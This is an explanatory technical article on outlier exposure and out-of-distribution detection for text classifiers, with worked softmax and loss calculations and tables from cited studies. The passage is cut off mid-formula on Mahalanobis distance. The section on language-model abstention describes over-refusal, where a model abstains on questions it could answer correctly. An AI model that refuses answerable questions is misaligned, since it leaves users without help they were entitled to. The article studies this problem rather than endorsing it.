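# Outlier exposure for text classifiers and training language models to say they do not know

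## Outliers, confidence and what it means for a language model not to know

Outlier exposure trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, to give low confidence to inputs that belong to none of them. The developer trains it to give low confidence to examples from an unrelated source, hoping that it will do the same for other kinds of unfamiliar input. Refusal tuning seems to apply the same idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots. The developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small set of chosen examples) to reply "I don't know" to questions labeled "unknown" or "unanswerable". In both methods, the examples cover only a small part of the inputs the developer cares about, and it is an open question how far the effect extends beyond them.

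### Why a classifier is confident about nonsense

Take a bank's chat assistant whose classifier recognizes three intents (an intent is the thing a user wants done): transferring money, checking a balance and reporting a lost card. For each message the network computes one number per intent, the logit, which is higher the better the message fits. A function called softmax then turns the three logits into probabilities:

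pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose a classifier gives "Transfer 50 pounds to my sister" logits of 5, 1 and 0.5, where the first is for a money transfer. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The network also computes three logits for a meaningless input such as "purple seventeen gravel the". If these are 2, 0.2 and −0.5, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07, so the classifier gives a money transfer an 80% probability.

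The probabilities have to add up to one and the list has no entry for "none of these", so lowering the probability of one intent raises the probability of another. The formula also keeps only the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three changes nothing, so a message that fits every intent terribly can get the same output as one that fits them all tolerably well. The exponential then magnifies the differences, so a lead of 1.8 makes a transfer six times as probable as a balance check. The least confident output possible is an even split among the three intents, but Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that softmax seldom produces an even split on unfamiliar input. When they fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, its top class got an average probability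 of 91%.

The missing entry reflects what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption. A model that has learned cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing only cats and dogs. Deployed classifiers also receive other inputs, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that the classifiers' confidence on these inputs can be misleading. Inputs of the kind that the developer trained a model to handle are in-distribution. All others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers.

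Softmax probabilities are still useful. The bank can learn very little from a score of 80% alone, but genuine requests usually score higher, so the order of the scores can be informative even where their values are not. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging any input whose top-class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold. In their digit experiment, noise averaged 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the method ranked a real digit above a sample of noise about 90% of the time. Researchers still use this ten-year-old method, and *AOE* (2026), a paper on outlier exposure, adopts it as its outlier score.

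### Scoring the detector

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If one message in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, and we can calculate both from ten invented messages to the bank.

| Maximum softmax probability | Message | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Who wrote Middlemarch? | outlier |
| 0.48 | Book me a table for two | outlier |
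| 0.55 | My card's gone walkabout | normal |
| 0.62 | Can I open a joint account? | outlier |
| 0.70 | Anything left till Friday? | normal |
| 0.78 | Shift 20 over to savings | normal |
| 0.80 | Purple seventeen gravel the | outlier |
| 0.91 | I've lost my debit card | normal |
| 0.95 | What's my balance? | normal |
| 0.97 | Transfer 50 pounds to my sister | normal |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it is the chance that a random outlier looks more suspicious than a random normal input, with ties counting half. Four outliers and six normal messages make 24 pairs. The Middlemarch question and the restaurant booking each score below all six normal messages, which gives 12 pairs in the right order. The joint account adds five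 and the nonsense string adds three, for a total of 20 out of 24, or an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

The false alarm rate at N% recall is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches N% of the outliers. To catch three of the four outliers (75% recall), the bank must flag every message scoring 0.62 or below. That includes the message about the missing card, so one normal message in six (17%) is wrongly flagged. Catching the nonsense string as well means raising the threshold to 0.80, which wrongly flags half the normal messages. Papers usually fix recall at 90% or 95%, where a few hard-to-detect outliers determine the threshold, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a very high false alarm rate.

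Papers differ in which class they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their false alarm rates. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, as the calculation above does. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat normal inputs as positive, so their false alarm rate is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. (In the table, accepting five of the six normal messages means accepting one of the four outliers.) AUROC is the same under both conventions.

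Neither measure depends on whether the model's answer is right. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the ideal outlier score is how common an input is among outliers divided by how common it is among normal data, which doesn't involve the correct label. They also ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on a set of images, once by how well each detected outliers and once by how well it found the inputs on which the model did worse than the best possible predictor. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 or 0.04 depending on the outliers used. On a data set of faces, the correlation was higher, up to 0.64. Still, a method can be good at detecting outliers and poor at finding the model's errors, and a language model that should abstain when it would be wrong needs a method that finds its errors.

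### Unfamiliar in what way

Outliers are much harder to detect when they resemble the data a model was trained on. Liu and colleagues call an outlier "far" when it comes from a different domain, such as the question "Who was the first American in space?" given to a classifier of sentiment in film reviews. A "near" outlier comes from the same domain but belongs to a class the model has not learned, such as a question about a balance given to a classifier trained on several kinds of transfer request. Their detector built on the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, without any fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.99 on far outliers to film reviews and 0.89 on near outliers within banking. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier found the same difficulty with a program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label parts of speech. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80,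 but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

Outliers differ in kind as well as in distance. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, a change in the features that decide the label, from background shift, a change in style or domain that leaves those features the same. Its example of a semantic shift is a flight-booking system that gets a request for meal vouchers. A move from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate a positive review.

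A classifier's confidence should respond to a semantic shift and largely ignore a background shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to p(text | label) × p(label). If the text is split into features that decide the label and background features, the two are independent, and the background is equally probable under every label, then the background term is the same for every label and cancels. Arora and colleagues compared confidence with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is, word by word, under a language model trained on the in-distribution text. Every word counts towards perplexity, so it also responds to background shifts. Perplexity was the better detector on eleven of twelve pairs of data sets that differed mainly in background. Confidence was better on the two pairs with new classes, for instance by 78.9% to 60.2% on news topics.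 Two pairs are little evidence, though a simulation with artificial data supported the same conclusion.

In one of the background pairs, a sentiment classifier trained on sentences from film reviews was tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. Perplexity distinguished the two sources almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.7%, while confidence reached only 57.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews, so low confidence would have been unwarranted. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would have identified the source correctly but discarded many correct answers.

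### When a language model should not answer

A language model also ends in a softmax, but over the possible next words or word fragments. It has no short list of permitted answers, and "I don't know" is one of the strings it can produce. What matters for it is the knowledge boundary, the division between the questions that a given model can answer correctly and those that it cannot. ("Know" means no more than that here; nothing turns on whether a model has beliefs.)

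A model may have no good answer to give for quite different reasons:

- It lacks the fact. Somebody knows the answer, but the training data did not contain it or the model did not retain it. Events after the end of training are the obvious case.
- The question rests on a false premise. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, give the example "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?"
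- Information is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, imagine an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, knows the dose per kilogram and does not mention the dog's weight.
- Nobody knows. Amayuelas and colleagues ask which stock will perform best in ten years' time.
- The request falls outside the assigned job. In *Beyond the Known* (2024) the researchers gave ChatGPT a list of supported intents and told it to return "unknown" for everything else. ChatGPT might be perfectly able to help with such an out-of-scope request. The system around it is not.

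Published collections divide the field somewhat differently. Kirichenko and colleagues also include subjective questions, and they distinguish missing context from unclear user intent. Amayuelas and colleagues include controversial and counterfactual questions. The boundaries between categories are not sharp, and Kirichenko and colleagues state that theirs overlap.

Unlike the other items on that list, whether a fact is missing depends on the model, which matters a great deal for training. Nobody can name the stock that will have performed best in ten years, and the phrase "in ten years" strongly suggests that the question can't be answered. A question about the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century engraver has no such clue in its wording, and one model may have the fact while another does not. From here on, an "unfamiliar question" means one that needs knowledge the pretrained model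 lacks, whatever its wording.

Abstention here means withholding an answer because the model does not know it or because the question has none. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, use the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. The narrower definition excludes safety and policy refusals, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well know how, so its refusal is not evidence of where its knowledge ends. Abstentions and policy refusals are easy to confuse because their wording can be identical. Valdenegro-Toro's example of a good "I don't know" is a chatbot's reply to a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, and a reader could not tell from the reply alone whether the chatbot lacked the knowledge or was following a policy.

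The opposite fault is over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues give a common formula for it, the number of abstentions on answerable questions divided by the number of answerable questions. But a question can count as answerable even if the model can't answer it correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answerable questions right and 40 wrong, and after refusal tuning it abstains on exactly those 40. The formula gives 40%, although the model has lost no correct answers. It would also give 40% if the model instead abstained on 40 of the questions it used to get right. Distinguishing these cases requires the model's answers from before the tuning.

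### Two predictions

If refusal tuning works on the training questions and on very similar ones, two accounts of what the model has learned lead to different predictions.

On the first account, the model has learned a boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't, so its abstentions should follow its knowledge. After training on geography, it should also abstain on the medical questions it would get wrong, and paraphrasing a question should not change its response. Training on unanswerable questions about the future should also help it abstain when it doesn't know an obscure fact about the past. On the second account, the model has memorized a pattern, so its abstentions should follow surface features of the training questions, such as subject, phrasing or length.

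Work on classifiers gives some support to both expectations. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers trained on varied, real outliers learned cues that also helped them detect other kinds of outliers. A classifier trained on images distorted with noise instead quickly "memorized" the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. For language models, Wen and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning teaches a general ability to abstain.

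Surface features that hint at whether a question is answerable are hard to keep out of the data. Kirichenko and colleagues make some of their unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. This is sensible for a test, but a model trained on such pairs could score well just by abstaining on short problems. Amayuelas and colleagues paired each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar meaning, which should make topic less useful as a clue. But the unanswerable questions came from paid crowd workers and the answerable ones from existing quiz and reading-comprehension collections, so a difference in style may remain.

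The informative tests use questions whose appearance is a misleading guide to whether the model knows the answer. Some questions resemble the ones the model learned to refuse, but it knows their answers. A model that memorized a surface pattern should abstain on these, while one that learned the boundary of its knowledge should answer. For ordinary-looking questions whose answers the model doesn't know, the predictions are reversed. A stricter test puts the same questions to two models that know different things. If each has learned its own boundary, they should abstain on different questions, even though the wording is the same for both.

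## Training a text classifier to be unsure on borrowed text

An ordinary classifier trains only on inputs that belong to one of its classes, so its training includes no examples on which it should be unsure. Outlier exposure adds such examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named the method in 2018 and tested it on images and text. For text, the borrowed examples were sentences from Wikipedia.

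Those text results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were tiny and pretrained transformers have since replaced them. However, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of outlier detectors for plant disease classifiers, still includes the loss function in its 2018 form. Auxiliary outliers also remain an option for text. In *AP-OOD* (2026), Hofmann, Huber and colleagues describe a detector that can use a limited number of them but also works without any.

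### The loss

During training the network receives both labelled texts and auxiliary outliers. For a labelled text x with correct class y, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), which is small when the correct class has a high probability. An outlier x′ has no correct class, so its target is an even split among the K classes. (An alternative is to give outliers an extra class of their own, as Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, later did.) The full loss is

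L = mean over labelled texts of [−log p(y | x)] + λ × mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)]

The second part is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's prediction, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the bank's three-intent classifier receives the sentence "The river rises in the northern hills" as an outlier and outputs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the outlier loss is

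−(ln 0.90 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05) / 3 = (0.105 + 2.996 + 2.996) / 3 = 2.03

Assigning a probability of one third to each intent would give a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, the lowest possible. Dhamija, Günther and Boult prove in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) that equal probabilities always minimize this loss.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K, which is 0.57 for the money transfer intent and −0.28 for each of the other two. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the others. Subtracting the gradient directly from the logits once would change the probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10. Real training adjusts the network's weights instead, and the network uses the same weights for every text, so training on a sentence about a river can also change the classifier's confidence on a question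 about Middlemarch.

If the same output had come from a genuine transfer request, the gradients would be −0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. A confident mistake on an outlier therefore changes the logits much more than a confident correct answer on a labelled text.

The loss acts on all the probabilities at once. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) first tried a simpler design that pushed only the top probability down towards 1/K. But if the second class had the highest probability, lowering it could raise that of the third, which then became the top class, and lowering that one could raise the second again.

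Dhamija and colleagues had published the same outlier loss a month before Hendrycks and colleagues did in December 2018. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which equals the cross-entropy minus ln K. Subtracting this constant lowers the loss in the example from 2.03 to 0.93 and leaves the gradients unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues' main contribution was to take the outliers from large, varied collections of real data and to show that the effect extended to many sources absent from training, in text as well as images.

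### Where the loss places no constraint

Why the effect should extend to other sources is not obvious from the formula. Suppose the network could learn any output for any text. Let a(x) be how common a text is in the labelled data, b(x) how common it is among the auxiliary outliers, and P(k | x) the true probability of class k. A little calculus then gives the output that minimizes the loss:

p(k | x) = [a(x) × P(k | x) + λ × b(x) / K] / [a(x) + λ × b(x)]

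A text that occurs only in the labelled data gets its true class probabilities, and one that occurs only among the outliers gets an even split. If a film-review sentence is certainly positive but equally common in both sources, a two-class network with λ = 1 should give the positive class a probability of 0.75. But for a text that occurs in neither source, a(x) and b(x) are both zero, so the network's output doesn't affect the loss. The test outliers are texts of this sort, and the network's output for them depends on the features it used to fit the training data.

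Dhamija and colleagues note that in a network whose final layer has no bias terms (constants added to the logits), the outlier loss is lowest when all the features feeding that layer are zero. They also observed that even an ordinary image classifier often produces weaker features for unknown inputs than for known ones. One favourable possibility is that outlier exposure strengthens this tendency until the network produces strong features only when an input contains evidence for one of its classes. The classifier would then assign nearly equal probabilities to every class for unfamiliar text of any kind.

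A network can learn features that identify Wikipedia sentences and use them to cancel any class evidence. It can reach the same training loss as a network that is unsure on unfamiliar text in general, yet its confidence on emails or restaurant reviews could stay as high as before. Telling the two apart requires tests on text from other sources.

### Three text tasks and ten unseen sources

Hendrycks and colleagues used three classification tasks:

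- 20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 19,000 posts from twenty online discussion groups. The classifier has to name the group.
- TREC contains about 6,000 questions, which the classifier sorts into fifty types.
- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains about 10,000 texts from film reviews, each either positive or negative.

Each classifier was a two-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. The version in pytorch-ood, a software library for outlier detection, represents each word by fifty numbers (*Source code for pytorch_ood.model.gru*). After ordinary training, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers for two epochs (passes through the training data) with λ = 1. The auxiliary outliers were individual sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

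They then tested the classifiers on ten other sources, none of which had supplied training outliers. With the threshold on maximum softmax probability set to catch 90% of the outliers, the 20 Newsgroups classifier wrongly flagged 42.4% of normal posts before outlier exposure and 4.9% after. The false alarm rate fell from 43.5% to 0.8% on TREC and from 74.9% to 27.3% on SST, where it remained high. These are large improvements for two epochs of extra training, and a network that had only learned to identify Wikipedia sentences could hardly have achieved them.

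The 27.3% comes from the paper's main results. The appendix gives a different SST average, and its AUROC matches the one the paper reports for a run that used sentences from Project Gutenberg, an archive of old books, instead of Wikipedia. Papadopoulos and colleagues reprinted the results source by source, and their averages (27.33%, with an AUROC of 89.27%) agree with the main results.

The baseline score, maximum softmax probability, was rather weak. In pytorch-ood's *Newsgroups 20* benchmark, which applies several outlier scores to the same kind of GRU, it has an average AUROC of 80.5% over three sets of outliers. The largest logit, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards, reaches 87.9%. A better score alone may therefore have been enough to produce some of the improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues obtained. The benchmark's figures are not directly comparable with theirs,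 and according to its documentation, the original results can't be reproduced because the dictionaries that turned words into numbers are unavailable.

### Which sources stayed hard

The averages conceal big differences between sources. These are the false alarm rates at 90% recall after outlier exposure, as Papadopoulos and colleagues reprint them:

| Source of test outliers | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
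|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences from an inference test (SNLI) | 12.5% | 4.2% | 33.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 18.6% | 0.6% | 32.6% |
| Image captions (Multi30K) | 3.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% |
| Translation test sentences (WMT16) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Web questions and answers | 1.2% | 0.9% | 33.6% |
| Emails | 1.4% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Newsgroup posts from another collection | 1.8% | 0.3% | 27.2% |
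| Web reviews | 1.7% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
| Weblogs | 2.4% | 0.2% | 17.2% |

For 20 Newsgroups, most of the remaining errors came from IMDB and SNLI. Without them the average would be about 2%. Oddly, film reviews were harder to tell from newsgroup posts than other newsgroup posts were. Length may partly explain this. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) reports that, in its data sets, IMDB reviews average 231 words and newsgroup posts on computers or sports about 220. A network that had learned to give low confidence to short texts, such as single Wikipedia sentences, would do badly on IMDB. But length can't be the whole explanation, because SNLI sentences are also short and were the second hardest source.

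The almost perfect TREC result may reflect an easy test. Every normal input is a question, while Wikipedia sentences are almost always statements. A network could do well just by checking whether the text was a question, and this would work on reviews, captions and most of the other test sources. None of the ten sources consists of questions outside TREC's fifty types, which would be near outliers, so the 0.8% is good evidence only about far outliers.

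A different problem with SST is that low confidence may be the wrong response to some of its "outliers". IMDB reviews are film reviews, so "positive" and "negative" apply to them. These labels also seem to apply to Yelp reviews, since Arora and colleagues' film-review classifier was about as accurate on them as on its own data. Yelp was also the source that the SST detector handled best. This problem doesn't explain the poor average, which would still be 26.9% without the three review sources.

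On images, this kind of over-caution can also reduce accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two image classifiers trained on the same ten classes, one of them with outlier exposure. Exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images from the known classes whose appearance had shifted. According to the paper, this happens because the loss trains the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs, some of which resemble the shifted images. The experiment involved no text, but the same conflict could arise for a sentiment classifier that learns to be uncertain about everything that is not a film review.

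Part of the weakness on SST came from the loss itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the GRU and the Wikipedia outliers but changed two things. They replaced the cross-entropy on outliers with the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K, and they added a term that keeps average confidence on labelled texts close to the network's training accuracy. The average false alarm rate on SST fell from 27.3% to 17.9%. For image captions it fell from 33.0% to 5.1%, so the original network's trouble with captions was not an inevitable result of borrowing from Wikipedia. Web reviews remained difficult at 36.7%, and Yelp got worse, rising from 11.3% to 15.6%. (The new figures for web reviews and weblogs are identical on all three measures, which looks like a copying error, so the 17.9% average may be slightly off.)

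### Language models and unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied outlier exposure to language models that had learned to predict newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, either word by word or character by character. At each position in a borrowed sentence, the outlier loss can push the model towards giving every possible next word or character the same probability. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, equal probabilities give the actual next word a probability of one in 10,000. The borrowed sentence as a whole then becomes extremely improbable, and this improbability serves as the outlier score.

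The false alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 48.5% to 0.98% for the word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character-level model. Flagging texts at random would give a rate of 90%, so the character-level model went from worse than chance to about chance at this recall. It may have improved less because English spelling is much the same in a newspaper and an encyclopedia, so a single character carries little information about the source.

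The probability a language model gives a text mostly reflects how typical the text is of the training data, so the word-level result doesn't show that the model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know. The sentence "The company said its third-quarter profit rose 12%" is typical newspaper prose, so a Penn Treebank model should give it a fairly high probability whichever company it refers to and whether or not the profit rose. After outlier exposure, the model would give a low probability to a well-known fact written in the style of Wikipedia. An obscure question in ordinary wording can also be typical text even if the model doesn't know the answer.

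A classifier can express uncertainty by spreading its probability across the classes, but to reply "I don't know", a language model has to give a high probability to those particular words in that order. If its distribution over next words were even, sampling a reply would produce a string of random words.

### Outliers that teach only themselves

The gradient in the worked example helps explain why the image classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noise-distorted pictures memorized the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers. Neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph usually have similar values, and noise disrupts this. Once the network has a feature that detects the disruption, it can output an even split for every noisy image. Each pₖ − 1/K is then zero, and the outliers have no further effect on the weights. The network has minimized the outlier loss without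 learning what its own classes look like. A clean photograph of an unfamiliar object doesn't trigger the noise feature, so the network's confidence on it stays as high as before.

Real images can have the same defect if they are too uniform. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the share of house numbers detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. But on two sets of photographs not used in training, detection fell from 13.6% to 9.9% and from 14.0% to 10.5%, which a test on house numbers alone would not have shown.

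When Lee and colleagues swapped the two data sets, training the classifier on house numbers and using the CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, detection on the same two unseen sets rose from under 50% to 100%. They attributed the earlier failure to the fact that house numbers do not represent the range of other images a CIFAR-10 classifier might receive.

They also used a toy problem to show that the position of the outliers matters. Two classes of points lay near the middle of a large square. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square remained overconfident in areas close to the labelled data. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square around the data, the classifier was confident only where the labelled points were, and its confidence stayed low out to the edges of the large square, well beyond any outlier it had trained on. However, data is easy to surround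 with outliers in two dimensions, and text can differ from the task's data in far more ways.

### Cues that give the source away

Hendrycks and colleagues found that Wikipedia sentences worked well as outliers only after preprocessing made them look more like the task's own data. Without preprocessing, the network could find easy cues to a text's source, and the resulting detectors were weaker.

Many such cues have nothing to do with meaning. The standard version of WikiText-2 replaces rare words with a placeholder and puts special symbols around hyphens. If the film reviews contain neither, a network can recognize a good share of the outliers from these marks alone, and differences in capitalization or punctuation could work equally well. As with noise, the gradients from the outliers vanish once the network has learned to use the cue. Emails and image captions contain no such placeholder,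 so a network that relied on it would be no better at detecting them. Preprocessing removes only the shortcuts the developer has noticed, and others may remain, such as sentence length or the impersonal tone of an encyclopedia.

A developer who looks only at the training loss won't notice that a network relies on the placeholder, since such a network may reach a low loss sooner than one that learns something more useful. Testing on held-out Wikipedia sentences wouldn't reveal it either, because they contain the same marks. The 2018 text results are more convincing because they include tests on ten unseen sources. These tests rule out the crudest cues, but not cues that happen to work on many sources, such as question form in TREC.

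Researchers still describe the problem in similar terms. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when outliers come from a different data set, detectors tend to overfit the differences between the data sets. According to *GAFD-CC* (2025), the method depends on how representative the auxiliary outliers are and can be biased towards the kinds of outlier that the network trained on. Both papers are introducing alternatives and cite no new experiments for these claims, but Lee and colleagues' results with house numbers support the concern. One response is to make outliers for the task instead of borrowing them, as *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) does with a language model.

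## What pretraining adds to the detection of unfamiliar text

Most text classifiers now start from a network pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it on a modest set of labelled examples, such as film reviews. Because the network has already processed many other kinds of text, the resulting classifier might flag a post about motorcycles as unfamiliar even without training on auxiliary outliers.

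Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using models that are now mostly of historical interest. The pretrained models were transformers, which compute a representation of each word from the words around it. They included BERT, a compressed version of it (DistilBERT), and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but was pretrained on more data. The older models either counted words or combined ready-made word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) by averaging them or passing them through a convolutional network (ConvNet) or an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU.

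The study tested two abilities separately: staying accurate under a background shift, and losing confidence on text that fits none of the classes.

### Staying accurate when the text shifts

To measure accuracy, Hendrycks and colleagues created distribution shifts from seven existing data sets. They divided Yelp reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product, reading-comprehension questions by news outlet, and logical inference problems by genre (phone calls or letters, for instance). They paired the short professional film reviews of SST-2 with the long amateur ones of IMDB. From the seventh, on sentence similarity, they took two sources of captions and two of news. They trained each model on one part and tested it on both that part and another.

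The contrast was most striking in sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones, multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. This was RoBERTa's best result out of four such pairings. When the models were trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 and the LSTM fell from 66.2 to roughly zero. On the Yelp reviews, most models, old and new, lost only a few points.

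Larger versions of BERT did not have a smaller gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, could widen the gap. On reading comprehension, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. More varied pretraining data seemed to help. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDB, compared with 5.3 for BERT Large.

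### Confidence on foreign text

To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model on SST-2 without auxiliary outliers and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The test outliers were newsgroup posts, image captions (Multi30K), translation test sentences (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two inference datasets (RTE and SNLI). The table gives the false alarm rate at 95% recall, in percent. Flagging at random would give 95.

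| Model | Newsgroups | Captions | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 61 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 88.4 |
| Averaged word2vec | 100 | 57 | 100 | 83 | 91 | 86.2 |
| Averaged GloVe | 100 | 52 | 84 | 72 | 77 | 76.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 94 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 92.2 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 90 | 85 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 85.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 61 | 65 | 75 | 63 | 70 | 66.9 |
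| ConvNet, GloVe | 71 | 63 | 56 | 63 | 63 | 63.1 |
| DistilBERT | 39 | 37 | 43 | 38 | 56 | 42.5 |
| BERT Base | 35 | 22 | 32 | 28 | 48 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 29 | 23 | 29 | 28 | 44 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 22 | 61 | 36 | 29 | 65 | 43.0 |

Several of the older models were near chance or below it. The word-count model had an AUROC of 0.17 on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about the sentiment of a newsgroup post than of a film review. The pretrained transformers beat chance on every source, but their confidence scores for outliers and reviews still overlapped substantially. A developer using BERT Base would have to reject a third of the genuine reviews to catch 95% of the outliers.

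BERT Base without auxiliary outliers did better than the GRU with them on captions (22% against about 33%) and SNLI (28% against about 33%), even though BERT was tested at a stricter threshold. It did much worse on translation sentences (48% against 17%). The two studies prepared their data somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pretraining provides only some of the benefit of outlier exposure.

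Although RoBERTa stayed the most accurate under shifts, its average false alarm rate was higher than BERT Base's and about the same as DistilBERT's, because of the captions and translation sentences. Its average AUROC was marginally the best, at 0.89, so the high false alarm rate came from a minority of outliers to which it gave very high confidence. The accuracy benefit of varied pretraining data did not clearly extend to detection.

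### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues offered three partial explanations for why pretraining helps: the pretraining data is diverse, there is a lot of it, and self-supervised training (in which the text itself supplies the right answers) may itself be helpful. Their evidence for all three came partly from image classifiers. They rejected the simplest explanation, that pretrained models are more accurate, because higher accuracy on ordinary data doesn't reliably shrink the gap on shifted data.

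They also gave a counterexample to the second. GloVe's word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and BERT on roughly 3 billion. If quantity were enough, the GloVe models should have easily outperformed BERT.

GloVe's vectors also come from unlabelled text, and that text was a broad crawl of the web, whereas BERT's was books and Wikipedia. So neither diversity nor self-supervision can be sufficient on its own. A more plausible explanation for BERT's advantage is that its pretraining also trains the part of the network that combines words. GloVe stores only one fixed vector per word, so the network that combines the vectors into a sentence has to learn from the labelled data alone. However, the study did not include a transformer trained from scratch on SST-2, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from the architecture.

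Pretraining doesn't protect a classifier against every kind of bad data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, flipped some of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDB and left the test labels unchanged. With 30% of labels flipped, BERT Base's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.4%, while that of an LSTM using word2vec fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. BERT Large and RoBERTa also lost more accuracy than the LSTM but still finished ahead of it, at about 88% and 89%. The paper's summary gives 80.4% for transformers as a group, but that figure matches BERT Base alone. These results don't contradict the 2020 study, because Mishra and colleagues did not test whether models recognize unfamiliar text.

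### Measuring distance instead of confidence

A classifier's confidence may poorly reflect what a pretrained network contains. Before the softmax, the network represents the text as a vector, often called an embedding, and a detector can measure how far this vector is from those of the training texts.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a text with vector v, and classes whose training texts have average vectors μ_c, the outlier score is

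d(x) = min over classes c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

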